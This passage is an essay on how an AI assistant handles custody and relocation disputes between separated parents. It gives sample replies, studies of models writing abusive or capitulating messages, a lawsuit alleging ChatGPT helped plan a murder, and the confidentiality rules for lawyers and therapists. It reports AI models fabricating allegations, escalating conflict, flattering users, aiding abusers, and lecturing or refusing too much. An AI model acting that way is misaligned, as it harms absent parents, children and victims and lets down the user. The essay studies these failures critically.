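> "I've been offered a job in [city], starting in [month], and I'd like to talk about [child] moving there with me. I know this would end your weekly visits. I'd suggest [child] spends most of the summer with you and sees you every month, and I'd pay for the travel. I won't change schools until we've agreed or a court has decided. What would you want to be different?"
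>
> I'd include the travel money only if you can afford it. What does [child] do on the weekly visits now? The other parent will ask what would replace that, so I'd like the draft to address it.

This reply asks two questions about absent people, states one effect of the plan, proposes a gentler version, and still gives the parent a usable letter. It offers no opinion on whether the child should move, because the assistant has no good basis for one. The question about fear comes before the draft because a parent in a hurry may copy the letter and read no further.

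The draft also contains promises about travel and schools that the parent hasn't made. The assistant should point out any that the parent might miss. A parent who has already enrolled the child would need a different letter.

### A fear with no facts behind it

Next, the parent asks the assistant to write in a court statement that the child is afraid of the other parent. The parent gives no reason.

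> What have you seen or heard that makes you think [child] is afraid? I can help you describe it accurately, even if it only happened once, but I can't state the fear as a fact without knowing what it's based on. If you have a worry but nothing specific to point to, we could write, "I am concerned about how [child] feels about the visits and would like someone trained to speak with them." I'd ask that you not question [child] to get material for the statement. If you think [child] is in danger now, that comes before the statement, and you should tell me or call the police.

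The assistant declines to write one sentence and helps with the rest. It doesn't need proof of what the parent reports. If the parent answers that the child hid in the bathroom before two visits in May, the assistant can write exactly that, as something the parent saw. It can also include "She told me she's scared" as something the parent heard. "She is afraid of her father" is a conclusion, and the judge should be able to see what supports it.

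Either mistake would be serious here. The child could lose a good relationship because of an invented fear, or be left in danger because the judge never hears about a real one. A refusal that ended the conversation would risk the second mistake to avoid the first.

The question has to be open, because asking whether the child has had nightmares, wet the bed or refused food gives a dishonest parent a list of convincing symptoms. Even an open question can prompt an invented answer, and the assistant often won't be able to tell. The assistant can remind the parent that they will have to sign the statement as true and answer questions about it. If the parent says outright that the story is false, the assistant should stop helping with that allegation.

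### Stopping visits before the hearing

The hearing is six weeks away, and the parent wants help with a message cancelling all visits until then.

> Has something happened that makes you think [child] isn't safe on the visits? If so, I'd get legal advice today rather than wait for the hearing, and I can help you set out what happened. If this is about the hearing, I'd keep the visits going. If you cancel, [child] would miss six of them, and the judge will probably ask why. Cancelling could also breach a court order, if there is one. I won't write a made-up reason for cancelling, but I can help you ask for a different handover place or ask the court for an earlier date.

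This plan, unlike a proposal, affects the child before anyone can review it. The parent can also argue for the move just as well while the visits continue. If the parent replies that six weeks apart will show the judge that the child copes without the other parent, the assistant no longer has to guess at the motive. It should decline to write the message but still help the parent prepare for the hearing.

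The usual default is to keep the present arrangement, but a parent who has good reason to expect violence on Saturday may be right to keep the child at home. The assistant shouldn't press that parent to follow the schedule while they look for a lawyer.

### A disclosure of violence

While discussing the proposal letter, the parent mentions that the other parent pushed them into a door last year while the child watched.

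> I'm sorry that happened. Are you and [child] safe right now? If not, please call emergency services. I'd hold off on the letter. A domestic abuse service can help you plan what to do first, and a family lawyer can tell you whether you can move before a court decides and how to keep your address private. You don't need to arrange mediation with the other parent. Could they see your phone, your accounts or this conversation? If so, it's safer to contact the service from a device they can't get into. They might notice if you suddenly turn off location sharing, so I'd get advice before doing that. When you're ready, I can help you write down what happened in your own words.

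Here the assistant withdraws its earlier draft, which names the new city. The warning about devices matters because abusers often monitor partners through phones and accounts, and AI systems often omit such warnings. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), experts reviewed four models' answers to survivors' questions about this kind of abuse. They judged 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and found that 60% omitted critical safety warnings.

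The parent's word is enough for this reply because the reply would do little harm if the account were wrong, since the other parent would hear about the move a few days later. Leaving at once with the child would harm the other parent much more if the account were false, so the assistant should quickly bring in a specialist service and a lawyer. In the written account, the assistant should again record what the parent says happened, without diagnosing the other parent.

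Believing a parent for the purpose of safety doesn't mean helping with whatever they ask next. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 James Gates, a North Carolina man who survived an alleged poisoning, sued OpenAI and its chief executive. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT fed his estranged wife's delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing, and then helped her plan his murder. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with police, Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports. A lawsuit is also one side's account, but if the allegation is right, the worst failure was helping with the plan, which would have been wrong even if every claim about the husband had been true.

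### When the absent person counts for too little

An assistant that gives absent people too little weight can invent allegations the user didn't ask for. For example, a parent writes that the other parent was late twice in October, and the assistant's first draft mentions "repeated lateness". The parent asks for something stronger, and the second draft describes "a pattern of unreliability that has caused our child significant distress". The parent never mentioned distress, but may not notice the addition, or may decide it sounds about right, and sign the draft. An auditor can find this error in a transcript by comparing every factual claim in the draft with what the user typed.

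Escalation is harder to find because each reply can look reasonable. After a late pick-up, a parent shows the assistant a curt text message and gets help with a firm answer. The next reply suggests keeping a log, and the one after that suggests a solicitor's letter. By Friday the parent has a draft emergency application. The auditor has to read the whole conversation and check whether the facts got worse as the assistant suggested stronger measures.

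Maariv's *הבינה המלאכותית השתלטה על הגירושים*, an Israeli news report, describes a Florida man who represented himself in his divorce and filed at least 145 motions. He later used AI to help write documents hundreds of pages long, which he filed until the judges stopped him. Someone that determined might have overwhelmed the court without AI, but most people used to run out of time or money well before they had written a hundred pages.

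Sometimes the user is the abuser. In December 2025, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026, *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*) sent six AI systems 1,600 requests each for messages justifying digital abuse, such as tracking or threatening someone. Four systems refused fewer than 1%. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most, but were 4.4 and 10.8 times as likely, respectively, not to refuse when the victim was a wife or partner rather than a stranger or acquaintance. Those ratios come from 300 matched pairs of requests, weighted towards scenarios in which a model had already complied, so they don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use.

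That audit counted a reply as a failure even if it warned the user before writing the message. That seems right, since the victim would receive only the message. Counting these replies raised the share of requests Claude failed to refuse from 0.7% to 3.4%. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that writes a paragraph about the child's needs above a hostile custody letter, because the other parent never sees the paragraph.

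### When the absent person counts for too much

Too much concern for absent people can be as easy to see as too little. A parent asks for a letter and gets three paragraphs on why children need both parents, with the letter at the bottom. Or the parent lists nine missed visits with their dates, and the assistant replies that there are two sides to every story and both parents have probably contributed to the problem. The assistant doesn't know that, and it can doubt the parent's account without assuming they are partly to blame.

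Many users want another perspective. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for advice on communicating with others. Most said their friends and family tended to support them unconditionally, and that AI gave them a more neutral view. Some said it kept conflicts from escalating. They couldn't easily tell whether the AI was neutral, and research on sycophancy suggests it often isn't. But their answers suggest that a parent may welcome a question about the other parent.

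One interviewee sometimes wondered whether she had done something wrong and wanted an objective answer. People whose partners control them often wonder this too, and for them a balanced answer can be dangerous. The assistant may ask a frightened parent to consider why the other parent got so angry, or suggest a few extra visits as a sign of good faith. It may turn "he hit me" into "we had a serious conflict". According to New Law Journal, there are still concerns that family courts in England and Wales minimise abuse allegations in disputes over contact with children. An assistant that softens an allegation before the court hears it makes this more likely.

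Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, tested for a similar failure. In their scripted request, a woman's boyfriend wants to see her location, and she asks for a letter apologising for refusing and promising to comply. They sent versions of this request to seven models in nine languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote a letter that gave in. The other five wrote one in 30% of English replies and 80% of Chinese ones. Of these five models' letters, 67% came with advice to the woman, which her boyfriend would not see, that called his behaviour control or something similar.

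The researchers argue that an advocate would help the woman think through the request and leave the decision to her, without drafting the apology, but they didn't study what happened to anyone afterwards. A woman who believes an apology will keep her safe tonight may be right, so a flat refusal could also fail her. The assistant could offer a short message that promises nothing and help her reach a domestic abuse service.

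In both audits the models went wrong by writing what the user asked for, although the user was the abuser in one and the victim in the other. The assistant needs to find out who is afraid of whom, and trusting users less in general wouldn't help it do that.

### What lawyers and therapists may reveal

A human adviser who can't talk a client out of a harmful plan may want to warn someone. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6* generally forbids lawyers to reveal information about a client's case without the client's informed consent. But a lawyer may reveal as much as they reasonably believe is necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". Other exceptions apply when a client uses the lawyer's services to commit a crime or fraud that would cause someone substantial financial injury, or when another law or a court order requires disclosure.

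Suppose the relocating parent tells a lawyer that they will enrol the child in the new school without telling anyone. The lawyer can argue against the plan and refuse to help with it, but usually can't warn the other parent, because a child's distress isn't bodily harm. However, under the Association's Rule 3.3, a lawyer who has presented important evidence to a court and then learns that it is false must correct the record, even if that means telling the judge.

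The main argument for secrecy is that it gives the lawyer a chance to change the client's mind. According to the rule's official comment, quoted by the law firm McGuireWoods, clients who can speak frankly give lawyers the information they need to "advise the client to refrain from wrongful conduct". For example, a parent who expected the lawyer to call the other parent about the new school would not mention it.

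States can strengthen the exception for physical danger. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* requires a lawyer to reveal what is needed to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, while the Association's version only permits it. The Association once limited the exception to imminent harm. FindLaw's *Debate over an ABA legal ethics rule underscores lawyers competing obligations* gives an example that this limit would exclude, in which a client dumps plutonium that will take years to poison anyone.

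The Supreme Court of California imposed a stronger duty on therapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff in 1969. Her parents alleged that he had told his psychologist two months earlier that he intended to kill her. The psychologist notified the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and released him, but nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents.

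The court held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim once the therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. That could mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else, depending on the case. The therapist should still reveal no more than necessary. The court let the parents pursue their claim without finding that these therapists had been negligent.

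Psychiatric organisations objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court replied that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. The earlier formula supports that conclusion. If a needless warning does 5 points of harm and a death counts as 1,000, a warning that would prevent the death is worthwhile when the chance of that death is above about 0.5%. The Bar Association's "reasonably certain" standard requires far more confidence, so lawyers and therapists treat the same danger quite differently.

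In *Tarasoff*, Justice Mosk agreed that a therapist who had predicted the killing should have acted, but he objected to liability for failing to predict it. Buckner and Firestone (2000) recall in *Where the Public Peril Begins* that many observers expected other courts not to follow the decision, though most American states now have some version of a duty or permission to warn. California's law now applies when a patient has communicated a serious threat against a victim the therapist can reasonably identify.

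### Why an AI assistant is in a different position

An assistant has only the text, whereas Poddar's psychologist had met him. It can't tell whether a threat is a plan, a line from a novel or something a tired parent typed without meaning it. Suppose 100 in a million custody conversations come before a serious attack, and a detection system flags 90 of them along with 1% of the rest. It would flag 10,089 conversations, and fewer than 1% of those would involve a real attack. That share is still above the 0.5% threshold, so under the formula, the assistant should give a warning in every flagged case. But the formula leaves out the parents who would stop confiding in any assistant once they heard about the warnings, including parents who need help to escape violence.

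Companies can have people review flagged conversations before contacting anyone. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that show the risks of reporting and of not reporting. In September 2026 police arrested a Florida woman after Anthropic reported that she had written to Claude about attacking a sheriff's office with a gun. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police, and in February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

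They propose that a company report only serious physical danger, only after a person has reviewed the facts, and share no more information than necessary. Normally the harm should also be imminent and the target identifiable. They compared these conditions with 27 public documents from six American companies. Only OpenAI limited reports to an imminent and credible risk to others and said that people make the decision, although its general privacy policy allows wider sharing. No company explained which facts decide a case. OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, but gave no baseline for judging that number.

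These rules are about dangerous users, but a parent who discloses violence by the other parent is the one in danger. Reporting it without their agreement could put them at more risk before they have somewhere to go. Many places require teachers and doctors to report suspected child abuse even without the parent's agreement, but those professionals usually know the child and the local agency, while an assistant may not know which country the family lives in.

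The assistant may also have no safe person to warn. If a user plans to disappear with their child, the person to warn would normally be the other parent, who may be an abuser the user is escaping. An assistant that hears only one side often can't tell whether this is the case. It should therefore never contact the other parent on its own initiative, and should leave any police report to the company's human reviewers.

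The same assistant may also be advising the other parent. A family mediator works with both sides too, but both know it, and the mediator can screen them for abuse. The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) tells mediators to check AI output themselves and get clients' consent before using a tool. It also asks them to consider whether the tool could create safeguarding risks, compromise confidentiality or make them look partial, and warns that mistakes with AI could worsen a conflict. A parent alone with a chatbot has no mediator to make those checks. The Council has separately warned couples against relying on AI for divorce decisions, according to Family Law's *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying on AI*.

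Suppose the relocating parent tells the assistant that they and the child are staying with a sister, and an hour later the other parent asks where they might have gone. The assistant must not use anything from the first conversation in the second. Keeping the conversations separate protects the parent who is hiding, but it also prevents the assistant from noticing contradictions between the two accounts. It can still tell both parents the same things about what a court is likely to ask, and ask each of them whether anyone in the family is afraid.
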